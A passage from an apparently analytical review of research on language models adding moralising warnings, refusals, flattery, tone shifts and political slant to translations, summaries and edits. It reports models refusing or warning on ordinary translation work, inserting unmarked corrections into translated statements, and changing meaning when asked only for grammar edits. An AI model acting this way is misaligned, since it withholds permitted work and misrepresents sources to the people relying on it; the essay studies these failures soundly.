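The added commentary had even less to do with morality. In 83% of cases it consisted of alternative translations, often with advice on when to use each. Gemini, for instance, gave two German versions of "More miniature stuff" and explained that one was more colloquial. Most of the remaining comments were about translation choices. Claude replaced the dollar sign in "$699" with a euro sign and explained that euros were more common in German-speaking countries. These additions appeared mainly when the source was short and gave little context, so they look like attempts to deal with ambiguity.

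Counts of "added commentary" are therefore a poor measure of moralising. They are also easy to change, as Briakou and colleagues report that telling a model to "output the translation and nothing else" works quite well. Refusals and comments also affect how good a model appears to be. On an automatic quality score, Gemini was in the top group for two of the eight languages, but for six once the researchers excluded every source text that had led any model to refuse or comment.

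Commentary does more damage when a reader can't tell it from the translation. The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, described this problem in a post titled *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*. The post is undated but probably from September 2023, since it appeared shortly after the project announced a conference held that October.

According to a GDELT Project post, language models translating Russian government statements often added corrections to the text without marking them as notes. In its example, the statement says Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed "all of the Nazis", and the translation adds a sentence calling this false and the invasion unprovoked. Someone searching the translations could conclude that the Russian government had admitted this. The GDELT Project also reports changes of tone, such as "Bidenomics" becoming "President Biden's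 economic policies", which can make an attack look neutral.

This practitioner's report gives no rates, prompts or original outputs. It introduces the Russian example as something a model "might" write, so the example may be a composite. The report still describes a kind of insertion that the Swiss benchmark would probably miss, because the benchmark's judges looked for warnings about sensitive content, not factual corrections in the middle of a speech. Counting such corrections would require a different kind of test, and which side they favour is a question of political slant.

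A follow-up, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, says that models refused to translate news about Islam, indigenous peoples, women's issues and discrimination far more often than other news. It doesn't give numbers either. If the observation is right, a rule against discriminatory language may have stopped reports of discrimination from being translated.

Other tests suggest that some refusals depend on individual words. In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), a model had to score a translation of a Chinese post complaining that a football referee was "black", which here means biased. The model declined and objected to "derogatory or offensive" language. It seems to have reacted to the literal English word rather than to what the post meant.

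### A narrow rule or a general tendency

The five models in the Swiss test received identical prompts, so the passages and instructions can't explain the differences between them. The most likely cause is post-training, because developers differ much more in how they teach a model to respond to disturbing material than in their pretraining data, which is generally a large amount of broadly similar web text. Pretraining alone seems unlikely to explain why Gemma 4 attached warnings to a quarter of its translations and Qwen3 to none.

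The models also differ in size, design and pretraining data, so this is not a controlled experiment. A better comparison would give the passages to one model before and after post-training. Tests by Nishimwe and colleagues come closer to this. Llama 3.1 refused up to 3% of requests to translate social media posts, and up to 8% when it also received guidelines that included preserving profanity. TowerInstruct, a translation model built on Llama 2, did not refuse any. Training on translation may explain the difference, but so may the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1.

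In commercial products, a blank answer or a warning may come from a separate filter that the company runs over the text, not from the language model. *MultiSlav* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of its translations of a standard test set, and Google's PaLM 2 for 0.12%. One English sentence, "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded", was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech. The GDELT Project reports that ChatGPT displayed a notice about a possible breach of its content policy while summarising a Russian news broadcast. Blank answers and standard notices are not good evidence of what the model itself would have written.

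System prompts, the standing instructions that a company normally supplies, can't explain the warnings in the Swiss results, because Wuhrmann and colleagues ran the downloaded models without one. The warnings came from the models themselves, and could reflect either a general tendency to moralise or a narrow rule learned in training. If a developer rewards answers that put a content warning on descriptions of sexual violence, for example, the model may add one to a court ruling, even though court staff have no use for it. A model with a general tendency to moralise would add the same warning. The passages in the benchmark concern sexual offences, including some against minors, or physical violence, so both explanations predict what the researchers saw.

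Two results make the narrow explanation somewhat more likely. Gemma added warnings to 26.5% of translations but only 8.2% of summaries of the same passages, although a summary leaves more room for comment. It also added warnings more than twice as often when the translation involved English. We would expect a general tendency to condemn wrongdoing to depend more on the wrongdoing and less on the task and the language. A general tendency learned mostly in English could still explain the difference between languages, but it would not explain the difference between tasks as easily.

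The reasons models give for refusing also resemble things a company might worry about. Claude's concern about copyright is one example. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes another, in which a model refused to repeat a Wikipedia passage naming people accused of sexual harassment or assault. It said the allegations "could be defamatory" and offered a "neutral overview". Defamation is a legal risk for the developer, and a refusal on that ground doesn't express disapproval of anybody in the passage. The stated reason may not be the real cause, since the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its answer.

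A competent human translator, like a language model, might refuse some jobs on moral grounds. According to *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), one international association of translators requires its members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as text about making weapons. But a competent court translator would be very unlikely to translate a ruling and then tell the judge that it was horrific.

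The two explanations lead to different predictions about bad behaviour that no safety rule covers. A researcher could test them by asking Gemma to translate a story about a man who reads his sister's diary aloud at her wedding, or who lets a colleague take the blame for his mistake. A model following only a rule about sexual violence would have no reason to add anything to these stories, whereas one with a general tendency to moralise should remark on the man at least occasionally. Such remarks may be rare, since nearly all the commentary that Briakou and colleagues found in the WMT results was about wording. But those texts weren't chosen because they described bad behaviour, and the models date from 2024.

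## Praise, optimism and neutrality in paraphrases and edits

Suppose someone asks a model to correct the grammar of a letter to the council that says "The new bus route is slow and never on time." The model could flatter the writer by putting "What a well-argued letter!" above the corrected text. It could describe the route more kindly, changing the sentence to "The new bus route is promising but often late." Or it could replace the complaint with a neutral sentence, such as "Opinions on the new bus route are mixed." Only the compliment is about the person asking, and the neutral sentence isn't positive, though people often call all three changes positivity or sycophancy.

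An edit can show a change in tone or stance only if the source text leaves room for one. For example, an edit can't make a glowing review much more positive, or make a letter more neutral if it expresses no opinion.

Flattery is harder to catch in edits. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic praise as exaggerated praise of the user before or around the answer. In an edit, such praise would usually appear outside the edited text, so an instruction to output only the text would remove it. Flattery can enter the text itself mainly when the text is about its author, as when an edit to a job application changes "I helped with the accounts" to "I played a key role in the accounts".

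Neutral wording can also be a way of pleasing someone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts "balanced" framing as sycophantic when it signals agreement with the user but leaves room to deny it. It also counts false balance that avoids offending people outside the conversation. So we can see that an edit made a text more neutral without knowing whom, if anyone, the neutrality is meant to please.

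### Student essays revised by their authors and by models

In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students drafted essays for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after reading an expert's comments. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the comments, and compared the results with the students' revisions.

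Each model was given five instructions. The paper calls one "minimal edits", but that prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. Two others asked for new content, one by finishing an essay from its first paragraph and the other by expanding on an essay's ideas. A fourth said only to revise the essay. Only the fifth, which said to revise it "for grammar", clearly asked for a faithful transformation.

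Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning by turning each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. Under the broader instructions, the models moved the essays further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region where none of the students' essays had been. Some of this may reflect style rather than opinion, since the models' general revisions were also more formal and used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns.

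Grammar edits changed the essays much less. Without expert comments, they moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 on the study's scale. With the comments, the shift was about three times as large (0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini). The abstract emphasises that meaning changed even when models had expert feedback and were asked only for grammar edits. But the experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the models had conflicting instructions, and the experts may have wanted some of the changes.

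Models asked for "minimal" edits still changed the essays substantially. Measured with a second embedding, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.051 and its "minimal" edits by at least 0.240. Claude replaced more of the students' vocabulary when asked for "minimal" edits than when given the general instruction.

Even so, a grammar edit could change an argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. The reversal may have been a slip, since Claude still concluded that America was not ready and the sentence no longer made sense. But Claude also added a more hopeful idea that was not in the student's text, that the country should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages".

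Another student concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5 mini's "minimal" version replaced this with the more neutral claim that they "present serious trade-offs". Its grammar edit softened the ending by limiting the student's verdict to the near term and adding support for cautious testing, but it made the opening more negative by adding that the risks and costs outweigh the benefits. All five of GPT-5 mini's versions of this essay still argued against rapid adoption, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe the models' edits as converging on support for self-driving cars.

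The researchers also counted emotional vocabulary, using a standard list that links words to emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of words in each category by less than 5%. The models' general revisions increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. The paper's introduction says that both roughly doubled, which these figures don't support. Optimism alone doesn't explain the increases, since negative words rose too. Part of the increase may come from the formal style, because removing pronouns and articles raises the share of emotional words among those that remain.

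Two other comparisons in the paper involve tasks that ask for an opinion rather than a faithful transformation. In an essay-writing trial, people who chose to rely heavily on GPT-4o-mini were 68.9% more likely than people without access to stay neutral on whether money leads to happiness. In a comparison of conference peer reviews, the average score was 4.43 in AI-written reviews and 4.13 in human ones, a gap of 0.3 rather than the "full point" reported in the abstract.

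### Arguments that became more negative

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) got a different result with the same student essays and other argumentative texts, some in German. They asked models to improve the arguments and looked most closely at Llama 3.1 70B, which received three example revisions with each request. It made 46% of the texts more negative and 27% more positive. Average sentiment fell from about 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

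Huber and Niklaus found no positivity bias and suggest that the model made the texts more neutral. The averages fit that explanation, but because the originals were mildly positive, they would also fit a model that made every text slightly more negative. The originally negative texts could show which explanation is right, because a neutralising model should make them more positive.

The percentages depend on an odd threshold, which counts a text as more negative if its score falls by more than 20% of the original value. A fall from 0.05 to 0.03 therefore counts, but a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 doesn't, although it is more than twice as large. Scores close to zero also produce very large percentage changes. The average change was +629%, while the median was −15%.

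The direction of the change in tone also varied. The short German texts became much more positive, though the researchers scored them on a different scale. Llama also made additions unrelated to tone. When an essay cited references, Llama sometimes invented more.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies included the student essays, so the choice of texts can explain only part of the disagreement. Some of the disagreement comes from the different measures they used. Suppose a draft has 10 positive words and 5 negative ones, and an edit of the same length has 14 and 7. The count of each rises by 40%, but a score for the balance between them doesn't change. The difference in measures can't explain all of the disagreement, because positive words increased more than negative ones in the essays Abdulhai and colleagues studied, which should have raised the balance slightly.

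Instructions and models probably matter too. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, varied both when they had small open models rewrite thousands of messages, including tweets, online comments and reactions to news. They measured what share of the original words and word pieces disappeared.

| Request | Changed by Qwen3 14B | Changed by Llama 3.1 8B |
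|---|---|---|
| Fix only the grammar, spelling and punctuation | 3% | 6% |
| Polish the message and keep its meaning | 10% | 36% |
| Polish it but preserve the exact tone | 2% | 37% |
| Make it more professional | 29% | 63% |

The grammar request also said not to change anything else, which is much stricter than "revise this essay for grammar". With that wording, both models left the tone almost untouched. When asked to polish a message, Llama changed more than three times as much as Qwen, and asking it to preserve the tone did not make it change less.

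Polishing hardly changed the overall opinion in a message. A program trained to classify messages as positive, negative or neutral did about as well on the polished versions as on the originals. But Llama's versions seemed to express more distress, especially when the original was calm. For the calmest fifth of messages, the program's distress rating rose by 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for the most distressed fifth.

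Chen and Chen compare this to an audio compressor, which can raise the average volume while reducing the gap between loud and quiet passages. Similarly, an editing model can add emotional words to most texts while making calm and upset writers sound more alike. That would explain why emotional vocabulary could increase while opinions stayed the same or became more neutral. The study used programs as readers, so we don't know whether people would notice the same changes.

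### Changes of tone in summaries and translations

A model can change a text's tone just by leaving things out of its summary. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases on average, with rates from 14.5% to 34.5% across the eight combinations of model and text type.

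The changes do not show a general drift toward optimism. GPT-3.5's summaries were more positive than the original for 7.9% of the reviews and more negative for 8.1% (summed from the published figures). For the interviews, the figures were 14.2% and 10.6%. Nearly all the changes were into or out of the neutral category rather than between positive and negative.

GPT-3.5 turned 74 positive reviews neutral and 26 neutral reviews positive. Whether this shows a shift toward neutrality depends on how many reviews of each kind the sample had. If it had 700 positive reviews and 100 neutral ones, about 11% of the positive reviews would have become neutral and 26% of the neutral ones positive, so a neutral review would have been more likely to change than a positive one.

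Some of the changes may also come from how the texts were labeled. One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that many texts mix praise and criticism, but the method forces each into one category. A review with praise for a camera and complaints about its battery could be labeled positive or neutral, and a faithful summary might get the other label. The study's public peer reviews, under the title *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), also include results for two newer models. Qwen3 4B changed the label for 27.8% of product reviews and 45.9% of interviews, and Gemma 3 27B for 26.5% and 41.9%, so the problem was not limited to the oldest models.

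*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares news summaries from 27 language models with summaries written by people. The models' summaries often contained more framing, the selective emphasis that steers how readers see an event. The measure doesn't distinguish optimistic framing from pessimistic framing, but the result suggests that the need to shorten a text isn't the only reason its emphasis changes.

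*Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared two systems that translated about a million words and word pieces of amateur Italian science fiction into English. TowerPlus, a translation system built on a language model, produced modestly more positive emotion words than Meta's older NLLB model. The direction of the overall emotional shift depended on the measure used.

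Both systems produced more emotion words than the Italian originals contained. This may be weak evidence about either system, because a word list can cover English better than Italian, and the languages themselves may differ. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) reports that human and machine translators both move a text toward the target language's usual amount of sentiment. A more cheerful translation could therefore reflect how people write in English. Similarly, the language pair explained most of the connectives that human translators added.

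### Flattery and the author's name

The evidence that models flatter people in ordinary conversation is much better. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much praise a response contained and subtracted the amount that the situation warranted. For example, solving an easy sum warrants some praise for a five-year-old but not for an engineer. By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses contained excessive praise, as did 15.1% of GPT-5.4's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

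Claude's excessive praise of users was most common where quality is a matter of judgement. It appeared in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry. If Claude has the same tendency when editing, it should flatter users more about a personal essay than about a laboratory procedure.

No published study seems to have directly measured flattery that a model inserts into a translation, transcript or summary. The closest results come from *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025), which looked at honorifics, the respectful word forms that Hindi and Bengali use for some people. When GPT-4o translated text about named people into Hindi, it used honorifics in 56.1% of cases, compared with 86.6% on Hindi Wikipedia. That suggests too little deference, though toward the person described, not the user.

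*Recalling Too Well* (2026) studied systems that condense past conversations into a memory. The assistant was less sycophantic when the memory kept the assistant's stance as well as the user's. A summary can therefore favour the user without adding praise, by leaving out the assistant's disagreement.

A label can change what a model writes about a text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models compared pairs of literary passages, some by people and some by AI. Swapping the authorship labels shifted their preferences by 25.8 percentage points, and the models gave opposite assessments of the same features. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models scored identical work higher when it was labeled as their own. In both studies the models evaluated texts, and none of the texts were attributed to the user. Saying "I wrote this" could plausibly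 affect a summary too, but neither study shows that it does.

To test this, researchers could ask a model to translate, copy-edit or summarise the same essay, using three prompts that are identical except that one says the user wrote it, another says the user's rival did, and the third names no author. People who didn't know which prompt was used would then look for praise in the output and in any comments around it. For example, the model might add the word "convincingly" when summarising what the author argues.

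If the model added praise to 12% of the summaries under every label, it would be generally positive toward the essays. If the rate was 12% for essays labelled as the user's and 4% for the others, the model would be flattering the user. A lower rate for the rival than for the unnamed author would suggest that it was also siding with the user against the rival. Adding a fourth label that names a stranger would test whether mentioning any author at all leads the model to comment on the writing.

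Such an experiment would avoid the main difficulty Vennemeyer and colleagues faced, deciding how much praise a person deserves. Two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with each other about which responses were excessive, and less with the researchers. Someone who asks for a translation hasn't asked for an assessment, so no praise is warranted. The experiment would still need many essays, because flattery may be rare in these tasks. With 200 outputs per label, a difference between flattery rates of 4% and 8% could easily be chance, but 1,000 per label should be enough to detect it.

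## Political and cultural values in translations and summaries

Most English speakers say "the West Bank", while the official Israeli name is "Judea and Samaria". A translator who finds the Israeli name in a Hebrew speech can keep it, though it may sound more partisan in English than in Hebrew. Writing "the West Bank" instead makes it seem that the speaker chose a name they avoided. *ETHICA-MT*, by Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, calls translation value-laden because it requires judgements like this.

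Political slant is therefore harder to identify than an insult or a compliment. Some cases are easy, such as the unmarked corrections that the GDELT Project described in translated Russian government statements, which are clearly not part of the original. But two competent translators might translate a contested name differently and each think the other's version is slanted.

### Slant that changes with the language

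*Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) tested three models on politically sensitive Hebrew and English texts containing terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4 shifted the wording to the left when translating into English and to the right when translating into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the source.

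A model with a fixed political leaning should shift the text the same way politically, whichever language it translates into. ChatGPT-4's opposite shifts make more sense if it was moving toward the usual wording in each language. A model that always picked the more common name would write "the West Bank" in English and "Judea and Samaria" in Hebrew, so it would look left-wing in English and right-wing in Hebrew. But the other two models show that the shift was avoidable.

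A study of Russian and Ukrainian provides a different kind of evidence, though it looks similar. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English version of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Writing in Russian in one chat and Ukrainian in another, he asked the model to translate the statement, then analyse its political meaning, then describe its signatories. In Russian, the model called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision". In Ukrainian, it called them a professionalised, pro-Western civic elite and compared civil society groups to watchdogs.

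*We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) cites this as a difference between translations that depends on the source language. But the source was in English both times, and Smirnov reports a difference between the analyses. The published transcripts also include the translations, which don't follow the same pattern. Both are condensed, and the Russian one is harsher about Zelensky. It says that his first decisions show a "complete" misunderstanding of the threats to Ukraine, while the Ukrainian one says that "in our opinion" they show a misunderstanding. The Russian translation isn't pro-Russian in its wording, and it mentions sanctions against the "aggressor state" where the Ukrainian one just says Russia.

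Even the analyses were less opposed than the labels suggest, since the Ukrainian one also said the statement used the language of an ultimatum and contained veiled threats. Smirnov ran each conversation only once, so some of the contrast may be chance. Still, the model had much more room to take sides when it analysed the statement than when it translated it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that answers to political questionnaires can also vary with the language.

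### Recipes for an unnamed enemy

Gorovaia and colleagues looked for political assumptions in a seemingly apolitical task. They gave eight models a recipe in English and asked them to translate it into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or, as a neutral comparison, "neighbour", without naming the language. In effect, a user might write in Ukrainian, "Here is a Ukrainian recipe. Translate it into the aggressor's language."

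They wrote the requests in 16 languages and paired each language with a national dish, such as borscht for Ukrainian, shakshuka for Hebrew, maqluba for Arabic and Irish stew for Irish. They also tried each language with a pancake recipe, which has no national association, and used English as a baseline. Each model answered all 196 combinations of language, recipe and word ten times, for a total of 15,680 responses.

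That total overstates the study's size. The models ran at temperature 0 (effectively greedy decoding), so ten attempts usually produce nearly the same answer. The study has closer to 1,568 separate observations, or 196 per model.

GPT-4o sorted the responses into translations, changes of tone, unchanged recipes, requests for clarification, refusals and empty answers. For each translation, it recorded the language and whether the model had explained its choice. It also noted any unrequested political or moral comments.

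The models often picked a language instead of asking which one the user meant. All eight translated into Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani. All eight also used Arabic for requests in Hebrew, Spanish for requests in Portuguese and Lao for requests in Thai. Russian was by far the most common target language, and some models translated into it for requests in as many as nine languages.

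The paper mainly reports how many directions a model translated in, where a direction is a pair of a request language and an output language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated in 11 directions and GPT-5 in 25. The other reported counts were 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 38 for Kimi K3, 39 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, 41 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and 42 for GLM-5. Claude and GPT-5 also asked for clarification most often, which left fewer translations to count, so their low counts don't necessarily mean that they have fewer political assumptions.

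When pancakes replaced the national dish, the most common language usually stayed the same but was chosen more often. The choice of language therefore depended mainly on the charged word and the language of the request, and the national dish added some variety.

DeepSeek, GLM-5, Kimi and Mistral Large gave reasons most often, and their reasons usually referred to war, occupation or colonisation. GPT-5 and Claude gave vague reasons. According to the paper's abstract, the Chinese models resolved the conflicts "silently", but in the detailed results only Qwen did so.

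### Whether the recipe task is innocent

The recipes contain no charged words, but the instruction asks for a translation into "the aggressor's language" without naming the language. The model has to decide who the aggressor is, which is a political judgment, before it can translate. Its choice of Russian isn't an insertion, because the user left it to work out which language to use.

The choice also doesn't reveal which side the model favors, because the model is predicting what another person means. Someone who writes in Ukrainian about "the aggressor" almost certainly means Russia, and a human translator with no opinion about the war would reach the same conclusion. The 2019 statement in Smirnov's study uses the word to mean Russia.

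Gorovaia and colleagues argue that their task is more realistic than a political test with fixed answers. They also think it is less likely to produce sycophancy, because a model can't easily guess the politically expected answer from a request about a recipe. But the task seems more likely to produce sycophancy, since a request in Hebrew that mentions "the enemy" strongly hints at what the user thinks, and the model can only complete the task by agreeing with the user. The researchers warn that translating into a language doesn't mean endorsing a political position, and that a model's choices may come from training data or safety training.

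They also report that changing the charged word changed the models' behaviour, and treat this as a sign that a single word can trigger political alignment. But the four words mean different things. India's former coloniser and its neighbours are different countries, so a model that gave the same output for both would be doing the task badly.

The word "coloniser" causes a further problem because the recipe is already in English. For a request in Irish or Hindi, the coloniser's language would most obviously be English, so returning the recipe unchanged would be correct. For a Brazilian writing in Portuguese, it would be Portuguese. This could partly explain why Mistral Large almost stopped translating into other languages when the word was "coloniser", which might otherwise look like reluctance to discuss colonialism.

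Some choices are more informative because the user's situation doesn't explain them. When the word was "aggressor", Mistral sometimes translated into Russian for requests in Spanish and Portuguese, which the study paired with dishes from Costa Rica and Brazil. Neither country is at war with Russia. This is good evidence that Mistral seems to have learned a strong association between "aggressor" and Russia, probably because recent news so often uses the two together, but we can infer little from it about what Mistral would add to an ordinary translation.

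No model, including the Chinese ones, defaulted to its developer's language. This doesn't show that the Chinese models are neutral about China, because a bias in China's favour could also keep a model from treating Chinese as the language of an aggressor.

Political comments added to the recipe would be much better evidence. Gorovaia and colleagues recorded such comments but don't report how often they occurred. A cleaner experiment would name the target language and vary only its description, as in "Translate this into Russian, our neighbours' language" and "Translate this into Russian, the aggressor's language". The model would then have no political decision to make, so if it noted that borscht is Ukrainian or changed the name of the dish, that would be an addition the task didn't require.

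### Translation quality in the European Parliament

Another way to look for political bias is to test whether a model translates some parties' speeches worse than others. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, collected European Parliament speeches that exist in 21 languages. They had five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families translate 23,386 passages from 2011, mostly single sentences, in all 420 directions between those languages.

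They scored the translations automatically in two ways. sBLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with the official human one. COMET is a trained program that estimates quality from the source, the model's translation and the human translation. Neither score can simply be averaged over all the pairs, because scores aren't comparable across languages. For instance, Llama 3.1 70B's sBLEU scores are around 41 for translation into English and 15 for translation into Estonian, partly because the languages build words differently.

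Lerner and Yvon therefore used a Borda count, a method from voting. For each language pair, they ranked the eight political groups by score, giving the worst 0 points, the next 1, and so on up to 7 for the best. They averaged each group's points over all 420 pairs. A group ranked at random would average 3.5. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with the groups ordered roughly from the political left to the right.

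| Political group | Points by sBLEU | Points by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left–Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens–European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 |
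| Members without a group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The three large centrist groups scored best, while the far left and the members without a group scored worst. All five models gave similar results, so the pattern isn't a bias toward the left or the right. The Greens come fourth by sBLEU but second to last by COMET.

Ranks also don't show the size of the differences. A group that came last by a tenth of a point in every pair would get 0, the same as one that came last by 20 points. When Llama translated into English, its average sBLEU score was 41.6 for the Socialists and 39.8 for the far left. The source language mattered far more, with scores from 33.2 for Lithuanian to 48.7 for Spanish.

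The scores behind this gap measure word overlap with the official translation, so even a large gap isn't evidence that the models inserted a political view. Suppose the official translation of a left-wing member's sentence is "We reject the bailout". "We refuse the rescue package" would lose points for sharing few words with it, although it keeps the speaker's position. "We regret the bailout" shares more words but changes that position. A model could translate one party clumsily without altering its views, or score equally well on every party while softening all their criticism of banks.

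The speeches may also differ. Lerner and Yvon checked the effects of topic, using parliamentary committee as a proxy, and of the speech's original language. Party still made a difference for most language pairs. But two parties can discuss the same topic in very different styles, and unusual phrasing is harder to translate. Models may translate smaller parties less well because what they say is rarer in the training text, just as GPT-4 was worse at decoding improbable sentences.

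Lerner and Yvon measured only the quality of the translations, not what the models wrote when they got a speech wrong. They have published the translations, so someone could check the errors. If errors in far-left speeches tended to replace the speaker's words with those of the centrist parties, they would resemble the image readers' misreading of "MMOTEL" as "MOTEL", and would be evidence that the models predict centrist views from members.

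Gemma at first offered several translations with explanations, like the models that Briakou and colleagues studied, so the researchers told it to give only the translation.

### GPT-3 before post-training

The most striking political changes come from OpenAI's GPT-3, a model that no longer exists. For *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) asked the model to summarise laws, speeches and philosophy between June and October 2021. They chose texts whose values they thought might conflict with those of most Americans. These experiments are a historical record and provide little evidence about how current systems summarise.

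The best-known example in "The Ghost in the Machine Has an American Accent" is an Australian gun law from 1996, under which owning a firearm is a privilege and public safety comes first. One of GPT-3's six summaries included a warning about "the end of the right to self-defense" and a call for Australians to "contact your representatives and tell them to vote against this bill". Four others kept the law's values reasonably well, and one blamed the Greens party.

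| Source | Summaries that kept its values, according to the researchers |
|---|---|
| Australian gun law | 4 of 6 |
| Simone de Beauvoir on what men want from women | 3 of 9 |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 6 of 20 |
| French government text on secularism | 1 of 12 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | 7 of 8 |

GPT-3's additions are easier to trace because it had received little of the post-training that chat assistants now get. When a current assistant adds a political comment, the cause could be pretraining or post-training. If a model has had only pretraining, its additions must come from the training text and the prompt. GPT-3 doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of pretraining, because OpenAI kept changing it without documenting the changes, and Johnson and colleagues noticed its answers improving during the study.

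A base model also responds to a request differently than an assistant does. One of the two prompts ended with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), which people put before a summary in an online post. GPT-3 was predicting what might follow, and on a forum that could well be an angry post about gun rights. The summary therefore shows what GPT-3 predicted people would write after a text like this.

A model can add a moral judgement without having learned to do so in post-training. After copying out the passage from de Beauvoir in French, GPT-3 added a sentence calling the text "a call to rape". In chat assistants, however, the evidence mostly points to post-training as the source of moral comments.

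### What the GPT-3 examples leave open

The evidence that GPT-3's additions had an "American accent" is weaker than the examples suggest. "Contact your representatives" sounds American, but the summary that blamed the Greens seems to draw on Australian politics. Johnson and colleagues attribute the calls for limits on immigration in summaries of Merkel's speech to American political language. But many Germans were also calling for limits in 2015, and GPT-3 wrote these summaries in German.

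The Merkel excerpt also leaves a lot open. It describes refugees' exhaustion and fear, then says that Germany must apply "clear principles" from its constitution. It doesn't say that Germany must admit the refugees, which is the value the researchers were looking for. A summary that says "we must decide who comes" adds a claim, but that claim partly fills a gap in the excerpt.

The United Nations texts are less stable than the counts imply. The convention gives women and men equal rights to decide how many children to have and when. One summary turns this into "The right to an abortion is a human right", which the passage doesn't say. The only summary that clearly contradicts the convention says that the UN's opinions about women "are all bad". Johnson and colleagues also count a draft recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, as stable. The draft says that people who develop and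 use AI should reduce its environmental damage, but several summaries mostly praise AI as a tool against climate change.

With so few summaries, the rates are very uncertain. One reversal in six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 64%. The difference between 4 of 6 for the gun law and 7 of 8 for the UN convention could easily be chance. The French secularism text clearly did worse, but it also differs from the convention in subject, style and language. Johnson and colleagues chose texts likely to cause trouble and treated even rare outputs as worth studying. This is a reasonable way to discover that a model can reverse a text's values, but it can't show how often that happens or which cultures are most affected.

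### Whether political slant comes from pretraining

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found much less side-taking in other base models than we might expect if GPT-3's summaries came from pretraining, though they used a different kind of test. They compared base and post-trained versions of seven models on questions such as which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an airspace dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds before post-training to about 18 to 1 in favour of China afterwards.

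The two results are compatible. A base model trained on both sides of an argument may give each about half the probability, which looks neutral on a multiple-choice question. But it has to write a whole summary in some voice, which may be partisan in one attempt and careful in the next. GPT-3's six summaries of the gun law varied in roughly this way. Post-training could then make one of these voices much more common.

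Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that their questions didn't reveal, and they didn't test translation or summary. In post-trained models, some leanings seem fairly consistent. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (Shabat, Guy and Radinsky, 2026) measured how closely models' texts about the war in Ukraine matched Russian and Ukrainian accounts of the same events. The leanings differed between models, but each model's leaning persisted when the prompt changed.

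## When an addition is evidence of a disposition

A political leaning that persists across different prompts is better evidence of a disposition than a single partisan summary, because a disposition concerns what a model would do in untested situations. Philosophers have mostly discussed dispositions using examples such as glasses and electrical wires, but the difficulties they found also arise with language models.

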